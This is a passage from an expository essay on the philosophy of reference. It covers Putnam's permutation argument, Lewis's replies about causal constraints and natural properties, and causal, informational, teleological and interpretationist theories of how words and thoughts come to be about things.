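
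This works for any language of this kind. Let I be the original interpretation, and let π be a permutation, a rule that sends each thing to exactly one thing and never sends two things to the same place. The new interpretation, I′, assigns π(I(n)) to each name n. To each predicate P it assigns the set of all π(x) such that x is in I(P). It follows that:

I′(n) is in I′(P) if and only if I(n) is in I(P).

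So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences with "not" and "and" keep theirs because their truth values depend on those of the simple sentences. Sentences with "everything" do too, because π rearranges the objects in the world without leaving any out.

Three named things give 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 interpretations, five of which rival the ordinary one. A language with names for ten things would have 3,628,799 rivals.

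A global descriptivist also has to count false theories as true. Suppose everyone believes that Etna is asleep and that Ada and Ben are not, when in fact Ada is asleep and Etna is not. Six interpretations make this theory true, including one on which "Etna" refers to Ada and "sleeps" applies to whatever is asleep. According to global descriptivism, people's words refer to whatever makes their theory true, so these people have made no mistake. They could go wrong only by contradicting themselves or by getting the number of things wrong, for instance by believing that there are four.

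As Lewis puts it, almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. Putnam inferred that a theory which passed every possible test could not be false, and he gave up the kind of realism on which it could be false. Lewis finds this incredible, because even a very well-tested theory might be wrong about the world. He therefore rejects global descriptivism as a complete account of reference.

One might hope to rule out the rivals by asking how the truth of sentences would vary if the facts were different. If Ada woke up and Ben fell asleep, "Ada sleeps" should become false, but on interpretation 4 it would stay true if "sleeps" kept applying to Ben. Putnam anticipated this with a more elaborate example, which Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe. He defined "cat*" so that what it applies to depends on the situation:

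- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, cats* are cherries.
- If a cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree, cats* are cats.
- Otherwise, cats* are quarks.

He defined "mat*" similarly, so that mats* are trees in the first case, mats in the second and quarks in the third. "A cat* is on a mat*" is then true in exactly the possible situations in which "A cat is on a mat" is true, provided that no quark is ever on another quark. But in the actual world, "cat*" applies to cherries. So knowing the possible situations in which every sentence would be true isn't enough to work out what the words refer to.

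### "Just more theory"

The obvious reply is that cats, unlike cherries, have the right kind of causal connection to our use of "cat". Putnam dismissed this as just more theory. *On Determining Reference* (Devitt 1997) quotes his objection that how "causes" can refer to one particular relation "is as much of a puzzle as how 'cat' can."

The small language illustrates his point. Suppose people tend to say "Ada" when they see Ada, "Ben" when they see Ben, and "Etna" when they see the volcano. A theorist proposes that a name refers to whatever prompts people to say it. This is too crude to be a serious theory, but it is simple enough to test. She adds the predicate "prompts" to the language, along with sentences stating that Ada prompts "Ada", Ben prompts "Ben", and Etna prompts "Etna".

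Putnam can reinterpret her new predicate along with the old one. On interpretation 4, "Ada" refers to Ben, so he lets "prompts" apply to Ben and the name "Ada". If he does the same for the other names, all her new sentences are true. The five rival interpretations remain, and adding more sentences about causation wouldn't rule them out, because he could reinterpret those too.

Lewis replies that this misunderstands the constraint. The theorist proposed that a name must refer to whatever actually prompts people to say it, not that a correct interpretation must make her sentences about prompting true. On interpretation 4, "Ada" refers to Ben, but the sight of Ben doesn't prompt anyone to say "Ada". The interpretation therefore violates the constraint, even though it makes her description of the constraint true. Only interpretation 1 conforms to the constraint.

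A twelve-year-old can't get into a nightclub by changing what the word "eighteen" means. He could make the sentence "I am over eighteen" true that way, but the rule is about his age.

Devitt had published the same answer in 1983. He points out that Putnam described this answer well, writing that the realist thinks "reference is fixed by causation itself", but then repeated his original dismissal without addressing it. As Button and Walsh put it, if causation does fix reference, then reinterpreting the word "causation" is merely misinterpreting it.

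The theorist uses the word "prompts" to state her theory and takes it to refer to something, but this doesn't make her explanation circular. A physiologist has to breathe while she explains breathing, but her own breathing isn't part of the explanation. Likewise, Ada could prompt people to say her name before anybody had a word for prompting.

Lewis imagines a debate in which a Challenger asks how any word can refer to one thing in particular. The Respondent answers by describing a constraint on reference. The Challenger then asks what makes the words of this description refer to anything, and he can repeat the question after every answer. The Respondent can't win this debate, but he may still have described the right constraint, in words that refer to the right things because of that constraint.

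### What we can't settle by stipulation

Lewis thinks people find Putnam's reply convincing for a deeper reason. Language is a human creation, and we seem free to use words however we like. So if a theory of reference is true of our language, we are tempted to conclude that we made it true by intending our words to work that way. Putnam wrote that "we interpret our languages or nothing does."

If that were right, his argument would succeed. We would have to impose the constraint by saying or thinking something, such as "let names refer to whatever prompts us to use them". But those words and thoughts would need an interpretation too, and we could reinterpret them like the rest of our theory. Lewis concludes that what we say and think doesn't determine what we refer to, or even what kind of fact determines it.

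The detective can still decide what "Jack the Ripper" will refer to, because his other words already refer to things. What people do can still matter too. For example, the custom of passing a dead woman's name to her eldest child can affect what "Ada" refers to, even if nobody has ever described that custom.

So a constraint on reference can avoid both the circle and the regress of descriptions. It can work without anyone describing it, so there are no further words to interpret first. But Lewis's answer shows only that there could be such a constraint. He is confident that there is one because Putnam's conclusion is so clearly false, and he admits that we may never find out what the constraint is.

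### Whether the answer is complete

Devitt later decided that his own answer had failed to explain why reference is more important than other relations we could define between words and things. For example, we can define a relation called reference*, which connects the name of his late cat, Nana, to his neighbour's dog Fido, and the word "cat" to dogs. A causal theorist can say which causal relation determines reference. But causal relations connect our words to a great many things, so somebody could equally pick out another causal relation that determines reference*.

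He compares being someone's father with a made-up relation that Bill Clinton bears to Newt Gingrich and Prince Philip bears to Margaret Thatcher. Only fatherhood explains anything, such as certain resemblances. He argues that reference matters because it helps to explain what people do. A woman sees Nana, has a thought that we would express as "I love that cat", and strokes her. The thought's reference to cats, unlike its reference* to dogs, helps to explain why Nana caused the thought and why the woman's hand ended up on Nana.

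This works best if we describe the result as a hand moving over a cat's fur. If we said she was trying to stroke Nana, we would already be attributing to her an intention about Nana. Describing only the movement doesn't presuppose such an intention, so it can help to show what is special about reference without presupposing reference.

Putnam also argued that causes can't distinguish cats from cats*. He claimed that if "a cat is on a mat" and "a cat* is on a mat*" are true in all the same situations, they describe the same event, and that one event can't have two different sets of effects. Devitt finds this hard to accept, but replies that even if it were true, it would not show that individual cats have the same effects as individual cats*. In the actual world cats* are cherries, which don't miaow when you tread on them.

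David Leech Anderson defended Putnam but accepted that nobody can refute a causal theory just by reinterpreting its words. According to Devitt, Anderson thinks Putnam's real argument lies in his doubts that a causal theory of reference could be both substantial and plausible. Putnam argued that the distinction between causes and background conditions comes from our interests and isn't built into the world. When a house burns down, for example, an investigator may call a faulty wire the cause and treat the oxygen in the room as a background condition, although the fire needed both.

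This threatens causal theories much more than the charge of "just more theory" does, because it could make them circular. When someone says "Ada", the causes of the utterance include Ada, the light falling on her and the speaker's mother, who taught him to talk. If Ada counts as the relevant cause only because we are interested in her, the theory explains what the word is about by appealing to what our thoughts are about, since being interested in Ada already means having thoughts about her.

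Devitt accepts that we may be the ones who single out one cause among many. He needs only some natural difference between Nana's connection to "Nana" and Fido's. He finds it plausible that there is one but admits he has nothing interesting to say about what it is. He adds that if Putnam were right, much of psychology, economics and history would face the same problem, because they also rely on causal explanations. That is a good reason to doubt Putnam's strict view of what counts as a physical explanation, but it leaves open which causal relation connects a name to its bearer.

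*Why the Causal Theory of Reference Fails to Immunize Metaphysical Realism* (Lampronti 2024), a master's dissertation that draws on work by the philosopher Igor Douven, presents causal theorists with a dilemma. If their theory is empirical, it is part of our total theory of the world, and Putnam can reinterpret it along with the rest; if it isn't, they are relying on magic.

Lewis can accept that the theory is empirical. Reinterpreting the sentences of a textbook on digestion doesn't stop people from digesting food. A causal theory of reference may turn out to be false, as any empirical theory may, but that is no reason to think reference can't be explained without magic. Putnam exempted people who claim a supernatural power to grasp things directly from his argument, and Lewis asks why. If reinterpreting "causes" defeats a causal constraint, reinterpreting "grasps" should defeat a magical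 one. Lewis also can't see why grasping Nana with a sixth sense would connect us to her any better than holding her in our hands.

Another objection is about knowledge. Suppose a causal constraint determines that "cat" refers to cats. When Ada says "'cat' refers to cats and not to cherries", her sentence is also true under a permuted interpretation. If reference depends on causal links outside her mind, how can she know, or even understand, which things her words refer to?

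Ada can say truly that "cat" refers to cats, because whatever determines the reference of "cat" also determines it when she uses the word in that sentence. She can also, for example, tell a cat from a bowl of cherries. None of this would persuade a sceptic, who can reinterpret every report of what she does. But the question was what makes "cat" refer to cats, and the sceptic is asking how Ada could prove that it does. Anyone who objects that she needs some further grasp of the connection before her word can refer is assuming the view Lewis rejected, that our understanding has to put the constraint in place.

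Lewis seems to have accepted in the end that he couldn't force Putnam to agree. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, report that the philosopher Barry Taylor convinced him in a 1989 discussion that he had not refuted Putnam. Lewis replied that Putnam hadn't refuted him either. Two years later he told a friend that he would have liked a win but was content with a draw, which left him free to go on thinking that "cat" doesn't refer to cherries. This seems reasonable, since whether he was right about reference never depended on Putnam's agreement.

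### Natural properties as a constraint

Lewis preferred to include causes in the descriptions that speakers associate with words, rather than use causation as his constraint. This makes these causal descriptions part of the theory that Putnam can reinterpret. Lewis therefore needed a different constraint to rule out rival interpretations, and he adapted a suggestion by G. H. Merrill.

The members of some classes have much more in common than the members of others. Pieces of silver resemble one another closely, metal things somewhat less, and grue things less still. "Grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Most classes are far more miscellaneous, like the class that contains a particular Tuesday, a teaspoon and the Danish navy. Lewis proposes that natural things and classes, whose boundaries follow real similarities and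 differences, are better candidates for reference than miscellaneous ones.

We can still refer to unnatural things, as he shows by mentioning an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. But a correct interpretation must strike the best balance between making our total theory true and assigning natural things and classes to our words. The balance is vague, so reference will often be slightly indeterminate.

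*Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) gives an example of how this rules out strange interpretations. "All cows are mammals" is true if "cow" refers to jelly beans and "mammal" refers to some set that includes them. Jelly beans are a fairly natural class. But we also believe that cows eat grass, give birth to calves and are larger than sheep, so we have to reinterpret "eat", "calf" and "larger" as well to keep those beliefs true. Each adjustment makes some other class less natural, until hardly anything in the interpretation is natural.

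Under this constraint, a theory can be false again. If an interpretation would have to use very unnatural classes to make all our beliefs about cows true, a more natural interpretation that makes some of those beliefs false may be better.

Lewis's preference for natural properties doesn't imply that all our words refer to the most natural ones, which he thinks are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. People talked about cats and stars long before anyone had a word for the properties of quarks. Lewis holds that the best interpretation balances the naturalness of what words refer to against the truth of what people say. Taking "cat" to refer to a property of quarks would make nearly everything people say about cats false. Cats are also a fairly natural class by his standards, because specifying them in terms of fundamental physics takes a shorter chain of definitions than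 specifying an utterly miscellaneous class.

The constraint has to concern natural properties themselves. If it required only that the sentence "our words refer to natural things" be true, Putnam could reinterpret "natural" to make it true. The constraint also must not depend on our opinions about which properties are natural. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride describe an exchange between Lewis and Mary Kate McGowan, who argued in 2001 that no property is objectively more miscellaneous than another and that some seem privileged only because we privilege them. Lewis replied that we could privilege properties only by having thoughts about them. If those thoughts depend on natural properties for their content, we can't also make properties natural by thinking about them.

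This is a good argument against anyone who wants to explain both reference in terms of naturalness and naturalness in terms of our thoughts. It doesn't show that some properties really are more natural than others, because McGowan could reject Lewis's claim that reference depends on naturalness.

### Why natural properties should matter

Shamik Dasgupta accepts, for the sake of argument, that some properties are objectively natural, but asks what makes them so important. Sider explains the challenge using a made-up relation called shmeference, which favours "shmatural" properties, such as being grue, where reference favours natural ones. Lewis may say that favouring natural properties is part of the nature of reference, but favouring shmatural ones is equally part of the nature of shmeference, so he would still have to explain what is special about reference.

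Dasgupta thinks that realists need to explain why natural properties deserve their special place in our thinking, and that they have no explanation. According to the abstract of Dasgupta's *Realism and the Absence of Value*, this suggests a return to the view that the world is "a structureless mess" on which we impose our own categories.

A realist might say that she was asking about reference and doesn't care about shmeference. Sider thinks every realist will eventually have to say something like this, but that it is too early to say it here, because it makes our preference for natural properties look arbitrary. He compares this to asking whether a drink made with apple liqueur is a martini. There may be a correct answer, given how people use the word, but they could easily have used it more strictly for much the same purpose, which is why Sider thinks the question isn't fully objective.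 Using "martini" for cows would be different, because the word would no longer serve that purpose.

We can apply the same test to reference. On Devitt's account, one purpose of reference is to help explain why the woman who saw Nana stroked her. Reference* doesn't help explain this, because it connects her thought to dogs. This difference doesn't depend on which word we prefer, so it gives a causal theorist at least part of an answer to Dasgupta. Lewis would need to show that favouring natural properties helps with similar explanations. Dasgupta could then ask why we should care about explaining rather than "shmexplaining", but the realist could reasonably reply that Dasgupta has changed the subject.

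*Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023) argues that Dasgupta and other anti-realists face a challenge similar to the one realists face. If so, the challenge can't count specifically against realism. In any case, a person who could not explain why reference is important might still know what makes "cat" refer to cats.

### Thoughts before words

Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, argues that Lewis never really believed that words refer to whatever best combines naturalness with the truth of our total theory. He thinks the view has obvious faults. It gives sensible results only if the logical words already have their meanings, and only for languages in which people can say a great deal. It also makes no use of the conventions by which speakers communicate, although Lewis had devoted his first book to them. And it could give our words meanings that even competent speakers have no way of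 recognising.

Janssen-Lauret and MacBride take a different view of Lewis. In a 1988 letter, he described his view as "inegalitarian-descriptivist" and hoped that once naturalness had excluded the strangest interpretations, the requirement that ideal theory be true could select among those that remained. They argue that this filled a gap he had long admitted. His theory of convention could explain when whole sentences are true, but many different assignments of things to the words would make those sentences true under the same conditions.

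Schwarz is right about the faults, whatever Lewis believed. A two-year-old who says "milk" has hardly any theory for an interpretation to make true, and her parents don't need to consider the structure of nature to know what she wants. The dispute over what Lewis believed also matters less because both sides agree that he thought language gets its content from people's beliefs and desires. He discussed words without mentioning thoughts in order to answer Putnam on Putnam's own terms.

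Starting with thoughts only relocates the problem, as Lewis says. Suppose Ada goes to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is milk inside. We would expect the same behaviour if she wanted ink and believed there was ink inside. If she then drinks from a bottle in the fridge, we can suppose she wanted to drink ink. As long as we adjust her beliefs and desires together, we can make almost any interpretation fit what she does. Lewis's solution is again to prefer interpretations on which people have natural and reasonable thoughts. It is certainly more reasonable to think that Ada wants milk, but it also seems relevant that she has often drunk milk and never tasted ink.

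### Where naturalness can't decide

Reference to numbers is harder to explain than reference to milk. Button and Walsh note that causes may explain why "cat" doesn't refer to cherries, but that it is much less clear what could explain why "27" refers to 27. Numbers don't affect us, and we can't physically pick one out. Mathematicians have defined the natural numbers as sets in more than one way, and the definitions work equally well for arithmetic although they identify 27 with different sets. Stewart Shapiro proposes that "27" refers to a place in an abstract structure that all these versions share. Button and Walsh reply that the place is an abstract object too, and ask why "27" should refer to it rather than to one of the other abstract objects.

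Perhaps arithmetic needs only to pick out the right structure, whatever occupies each place, but even this is difficult. Arithmetic stated in ordinary first-order logic has interpretations of every infinite size, so they can't all have the same structure. Richard Dedekind proved that a stronger version of arithmetic has only one structure. But his proof requires phrases such as "every set of numbers" to cover absolutely all such sets, and a follower of Putnam will ask what makes them do so. Lewis's distinction between describing a constraint and conforming to it helps only if there is a constraint to conform to, and it isn't obvious what that would be in mathematics. Some philosophers have accepted that "27" doesn't refer to any one thing.

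Appealing to naturalness also can't settle which of two exactly similar things a name refers to. In the mirrored universe, we could reinterpret each name as referring to the duplicate of the thing it named before, so that "Leonard" referred to Leonard*. General predicates such as "cat" would still apply to the same things. This interpretation would use classes just as natural as before, and it would make Alice's general beliefs about cats and gardens just as true. But Alice uses "Leonard" for the cat who sits on her lap, and she has never been near Leonard*.

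## Accounts of what could end the regress

Devitt's regress argument implies that some words must relate to the world without depending on other words. Lewis's answer to the "just more theory" objection shows that such a relation could fix reference without anyone describing it. Philosophers have looked for this relation in the history of words, in the reliable causes of thoughts, in biological function, in the way people interpret one another and in conscious experience.

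We can ask of each proposal whether its explanation uses a notion that already involves aboutness, and if so, where. Causal theorists ask this about their own accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, they assume that one can explain how thoughts get their content without using any other notion of meaning or content.

Whether a theory of reference or intentionality is circular depends on the facts it cites, not the words used to state them. Grice's account of speaker meaning, for example, cites intentions, which are themselves about things, so it leaves their aboutness unexplained. A theory can also avoid circularity and still be clearly false. An example is the theory that every word refers to the heaviest object within a mile of the speaker.

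### Naming a thing and passing on the name

On the causal-historical account, speakers refer to a thing because a chain of uses links them to an occasion when somebody named it, usually while perceiving it. They do not need to know anything about the chain. Devitt remarks that many philosophers have rejected the account for this reason, because they expect anyone who understands a name to know what determines its reference.

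Not every causal chain preserves reference. Kripke notes that "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint, although children who use the name probably aren't referring to him. He also imagines a teacher who tells his class that George Smith squared the circle. The teacher has used the first name that occurred to him, which happens to be his neighbour's. A causal chain runs from the neighbour to the pupils, but Kripke doubts that they have a false belief about the neighbour.

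Kripke dealt with the aardvark called Napoleon by requiring each learner to intend to keep the earlier reference. This brings aboutness into his account, because the intention is itself about what other people refer to. The intention can also fail. *Causal historical theory of reference* describes an example from Gareth Evans, in which Marco Polo meant to use "Madagascar" as the local people did. They used it for part of the African mainland, but he applied it to the island, and it is now the island's name. Devitt can explain this change by pointing out that people ground a name again whenever they use it while perceiving its bearer, as sailors have done for centuries when they looked at the island and called it "Madagascar".

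McKinsey (1978) argued in *Names and Intentionality* that causal theorists also need to say more about what speakers have in mind. A man comes home with a friend, sees a cat on the kitchen floor and says, "This is Nana." The cat is really Jemima, one of Nana's offspring. He intends to refer both to the cat in front of him and to Nana, so his utterance has suitable causal links with both. Yet "Nana" refers to Nana, since otherwise he would not have made a mistake. McKinsey explains this by saying that the man intends to refer to the cat on the floor only because he intends to refer to Nana and thinks that this is her.

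Something must then make the more basic intention be about Nana. If the man would express it as an intention to refer to "the cat I raised from a kitten", it is about whichever cat satisfies that description, and the causal theorist is relying on descriptions again. Otherwise she must say which causal relation connects the intention with Nana. In 2009 McKinsey complained that nobody had described this relation clearly in over three decades.

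Devitt hoped to explain what speakers have in mind by appealing to the chain itself. On his view, the man has Nana in mind if he is exercising an ability to refer to her by that name that he acquired through a chain of the right kind. This would avoid circularity if a theorist could describe the chain without mentioning intentions. That idea has some plausibility, since a toddler may pick up "Nana" by copying her mother, without any thoughts about reference. But the difference between the toddler's copying and the aardvark owner's reuse of "Napoleon" is much harder to state without mentioning what each of them intends.

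### Twin Earth

Putnam extended the causal account from names to words for kinds of substance and animal. *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) describes a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a distant planet almost exactly like ours, where some people speak English. The liquid in its lakes and rivers, which they call "water", is not H₂O but a substance with a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and at normal temperatures nobody could tell the two apart without chemistry.

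Putnam then goes back to 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings and say the same things to themselves about "water". If a speaker's psychological state were enough to determine what his words refer to, there would be a function f such that:

reference of "water" for a speaker = f(the speaker's psychological state).

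The two men are in the same state, so f would have to give the same liquid for both. But Oscar is talking about H₂O and his twin about XYZ, so there is no such function. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head."

Putnam's other examples depend less on chemistry. For instance, he admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly alike, yet he refers to elms when he says "elm". On a version of Twin Earth where the two words were swapped, his duplicate would refer to beeches when he said "elm".

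These examples refute the idea that general descriptions in a speaker's mind determine what "water" refers to, but not the idea that anchored descriptions do. Oscar may think of water as the liquid in the lakes around here, and that description fits H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Twin Earth is therefore another version of the duplicate garden, except that the duplicates are not quite perfect.

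Putnam's own explanation starts with a sample. Someone points to a glass and says, "This liquid is called water." From then on:

x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass.

Scientists have to discover what counts as the same liquid, so a speaker in 1750 could apply the word "water" correctly without knowing what made it correct. But if the glass the speaker points to turns out to contain gin, the speaker doesn't want anyone to accept the definition. Putnam allows for this by adding that the sample must be the same liquid as most of what people have called "water" before. This condition is reasonable, and its reliance on earlier uses is harmless if those uses go back to other samples. The definition's use of the word "liquid" is a bigger problem.

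### Horse, mammal or pet

Suppose somebody introduces "horse" by pointing at a few horses. The word will then apply to everything that bears a certain relation R to the samples:

x is a horse if and only if x bears R to the samples.

Suppose people introduce a word by naming some sample horses. If the word applies to everything of the same species as the samples, it covers all horses. But the samples are also mammals, and if the word applies to everything in the same class of vertebrates, it covers whales and mice as well. Some of the samples may also be pets or investments. The theorist must therefore explain why people named the animals as horses and not as mammals or pets. Devitt calls this the qua-problem, from the Latin for "as".

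Further samples can rule out meanings that don't cover every horse, but not broader ones. If some of the samples are wild, the word can't mean "pet". But every horse is a mammal, so pointing at more horses will never exclude "mammal". Names for individuals raise a similar difficulty. Anyone who saw Aristotle also saw a part of his body, and a short stage of his life that ended when he left the room, but "Aristotle" refers to the whole man.

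In Putnam's example, the audience knows from the word "liquid" which R to use. The person who introduced "horse" could likewise have been thinking of the samples as members of a species. But then she would already have been thinking about species, and we would need to explain how. If we say she had learned about species from samples, we have to explain what made them samples of species. In *On Determining Reference*, Devitt doubts that causal history alone can solve the problem. The theory relies on aboutness most clearly at this point, even if no speaker ever intends to preserve a reference.

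People also refuse to call cows "horses", but a theorist can use this as evidence that "horse" doesn't mean "mammal" only if she can tell which refusals are mistakes. People sometimes refuse to apply a word to things it is true of. For example, they might refuse to call a very small horse a "horse" because it looks like a dog.

### Reliable correlation

Another family of theories begins with things that nobody thinks are mistaken. Smoke carries information about fire, and the rings in a stump carry information about the age of the tree. Perhaps a thought is about horses because horses reliably cause thoughts of that type. Fred Dretske developed this idea in 1981 with concepts from the mathematical theory of information. In his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if:

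P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

In this definition, k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Knowledge is about things, so the definition mentions aboutness. Dretske thought this was harmless because a theorist could trace the knowledge back to information that required no earlier knowledge, just as Martha's borrowed reference to Einstein traces back to someone who didn't borrow it.

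Error is a much greater problem. Suppose one "horse" thought in a hundred comes from seeing a zebra covered in mud, and the other ninety-nine come from horses. The probability that a horse is present is then 0.99, not 1, so the thought doesn't carry the information that a horse is present. It does carry the information that a horse or a muddy zebra is present. If a thought means the information it carries, this one means "horse or muddy zebra", and a person who has it on seeing the zebra is right. Fodor named this the disjunction problem. It doesn't arise for smoke, because smoke without fire isn't false in the way a thought can be.

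One response is that only causes operating in normal conditions determine what a thought is about. In good light and at close range, for example, nobody mistakes a zebra for a horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several difficulties with this response. Even in good light, the horse causes the thought by way of a pattern on the retina, and the response doesn't explain why the thought isn't about the pattern. Fodor also asked why a thought that means "horse" in good light should still mean "horse" at dusk, when zebras produce it too. A theorist could define good light as the conditions in which people recognise horses correctly, but that would be circular, because recognising a horse correctly means having a true thought about horses.

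Dretske responded by considering how people acquire the thought "horse". During a period of training, a teacher makes sure that the learner has the thought only when there is a horse. If a zebra triggers it after that, the thought is an error. Fodor objected that a muddy zebra would also have triggered the thought if one had wandered past during training. So the learner's dispositions during training fit "horse or muddy zebra" just as well as "horse". Saying that the teacher was teaching her about horses would exclude the zebra only by appealing to the teacher's intentions. It is also hard to say when the training ends, since children use words both rightly and wrongly for years.

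### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory drops normal conditions and training. He starts from the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. If we write H for the type of thought, H means "horse" provided that:

- It is a law that horses cause H.
- Anything else that causes H does so only because horses do, while horses would cause H even if the other thing did not.
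- The dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the connections arose.

Muddy zebras cause H because they look like horses. If horses stopped causing H, muddy zebras would stop too, but if people learned to look for stripes under the mud, zebras would stop causing H and horses would still cause it. Fodor needs the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean food.

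These conditions are stated without using the notion of meaning, but it is difficult to say when they hold without using it. Putnam devoted a chapter, *A Theory of Reference*, to this problem. He points out that people don't ordinarily ask what would happen if cats didn't cause people to say "cat". If someone did ask, we would want to know what situation they had in mind. We might imagine that "cat" referred to something else, in which case pictures of cats would stop causing people to say "cat". But Fodor can't appeal to that situation, because he is trying to define reference.

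Putnam adds an example in which this way of imagining things gives the wrong result. Soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers both cause people to say "soldier". For the word to mean soldiers, real soldiers would have to keep causing it if impostors stopped. Putnam thinks that if impostors stopped causing it, this would most likely be because the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers would stop causing it too. One could instead imagine that people had become infallible at spotting impostors, but that situation is much stranger, and describing it involves saying what people know.

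Putnam also asks what Fodor means by "cause". Suppose it covers everything that contributes to an event. Then the past behaviour of English speakers causes people to say "cat" today. Without that behaviour, there would be no such word, and cats wouldn't cause anyone to say it. If the word meant something else, cats wouldn't cause people to say it, but the behaviour of past speakers still would. So by Fodor's conditions, "cat" should refer to the past behaviour of English speakers. Fodor can avoid this by using "cause" in the ordinary selective sense, but then he faces Putnam's point about the house fire, that which causes we select depends on our interests.

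Several other examples count against the theory whether or not it is circular. An electrode in the brain might produce H regardless of what horses do, which would violate the second condition. Putnam also imagines a word, "superbillionaire", for anyone with at least a hundred billion dollars. If the few people who qualify hid their wealth and never used the word, they might never cause anyone to say it, yet it would still refer to them. Fodor could reply that words with strict definitions need separate treatment, or that his theory is really about an innate language of thought. The first reply requires him to find out which words have such definitions, and Putnam thinks this means interpreting the language first.

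The most serious question is why zebras' causing H should depend in this way on horses' causing it. H is a physical event in the brain, and plenty of things could produce it. If the explanation is that H means "horse" and people mistake zebras for horses, then H can't mean "horse" because of the dependence, on Pepp's assumption that such explanations run one way. Fodor therefore needs another explanation. He may be entitled to leave that to psychology, since his conditions could be true before anyone knows why. Until somebody supplies it, though, we don't know whether the dependence is the source of meaning or one of its effects.

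### Biological function and the frog

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau use biological functions to explain how a thought can be false. A thing can have a function without performing it. Sperm, for example, have the function of fertilising eggs, although nearly all of them fail. On Millikan's theory, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that explains why it exists. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so their function is to pump blood. If a state of a rabbit's brain exists because similar states helped earlier rabbits escape from dogs, its function is connected with dogs. It can then be false when a fox triggers it in bad light.

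Some functions depend on minds. The height of mercury in a glass tube varies with both temperature and air pressure, and the people who use the tube decide whether it is a thermometer or a pressure gauge. But nobody decided what hearts are for. Some rabbits in a population may freeze when a dog appears and so live longer than the rest, and their young inherit the tendency. This happens without anyone thinking about it, so the theory seems to meet the test better than its rivals.

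The usual test case is the frog, which shoots out its tongue at passing flies. Cells in its visual system respond to small dark moving things, and it snaps just as readily at a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. We could say that the cells signal a fly, or food, or a small dark moving thing. On the last reading, a frog that swallows a pellet has represented the world correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

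Millikan looks at how the rest of the frog uses the signal. Snapping helped earlier frogs survive only when they caught food, so the signal means food and is false when a pellet triggers it. Papineau's theory has a similar result for creatures with desires. He holds that a belief's truth condition is whatever would make actions based on it satisfy the desires behind them, and that a desire's biological purpose determines what would satisfy it.

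Fodor replied that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were mostly flies and flies were food, so a frog that snapped at any of these did equally well. The same problem arises for rabbits, which survive by freezing when they see a dog, but also by freezing when they see anything that looks like one. Millikan and Karen Neander answered that avoiding dogs, not lookalikes, explains the rabbits' survival, because only the dogs eat them. Nicholas Agar pointed out that by this reasoning the rabbit's signal should mean something like "predator", because it would have helped just as much if the dogs had been wolves.

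Millikan can say that evolution "selected for" recognising dogs without implying that evolution had dogs in mind, since one fact can explain a rabbit's survival better than another without anyone preferring it. Philosophers still disagree about which explanation gives the content. It's hard to see what would settle this for the frog, and perhaps nothing does. A frog's signal might be about its prey without being definitely about flies or about food. This answer is much less attractive for people, who can distinguish a fly from a lead pellet and wonder whether a fly is edible.

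The theory has more trouble with thoughts that evolution couldn't have prepared us for, such as Devitt's example, the belief that computers make writing easier. Millikan has to show that even this belief has a biological function, perhaps because more general abilities that did evolve produced it. Fodor doubted that selection could work on single concepts, since brains differ too much and change too easily. The theory also implies that if a cosmic accident produced an exact replica of Bertrand Russell, the replica would have no thoughts about anything, because nothing in it would have a history of selection. Its defenders accept this, but many other people find it incredible that a creature could discuss logic without having any thoughts about logic.

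### The best interpretation

Davidson and Lewis start from the whole person. An interpreter assigns things to a speaker's words and checks whether the speaker then makes sense. If not, she changes the assignments until she finds the set that makes the most sense of everything the speaker does. On this view, there is no fact about what the words mean beyond what the best interpretation assigns to them. Putnam explains in *A Theory of Reference* that Fodor hoped to avoid this view because it rules out determining the reference of a word on its own.

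The theory doesn't require anyone to carry out the interpretation. One assignment could fit Ben's life best even if he lived alone on an island, just as there is a shortest road route from Palermo to Catania even if nobody has measured the alternatives. If a state were about something only because an actual interpreter had interpreted it, the theory would lead to a regress. Ben's thoughts would depend on Ada's interpretation of him, which also consists of thoughts, and those would need a third interpreter or else depend on Ben's thoughts about Ada.

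In a 1974 paper, Lewis imagined that we knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He wasn't asking how we could find this out in practice. On his account, the correct assignment of beliefs and desires to Karl is the one that best meets certain standards. For example, Karl's beliefs should be reasonable given what he has seen, and his actions should make sense given his beliefs and desires.

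These standards mention beliefs and desires, but this isn't obviously circular. Lewis can check a proposed assignment against them, much as a logician can check whether an interpretation makes a set of sentences true without assuming that the sentences already had a meaning. He can therefore start from facts that don't involve aboutness. He still has to explain why these are the right standards. If they are right only because people use them when they think about one another, he has relied on people's thoughts after all. He could reply that the standards describe what beliefs and desires are, and would do so even if nobody had noticed. He also has to include a preference for natural and reasonable contents, as the example of Ada wanting milk and not ink showed, and critics can ask what justifies that preference.

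Davidson's version uses aboutness much earlier. His interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker holds true in various circumstances. Davidson acknowledged that holding a sentence true is an attitude to it, but he chose this attitude because an interpreter can recognise it before she knows what the sentence means. She can see that a speaker assents to "Es regnet" mostly when it rains, and then guess that the sentence means it is raining. She also applies the principle of charity, interpreting people as mostly right and mostly consistent.

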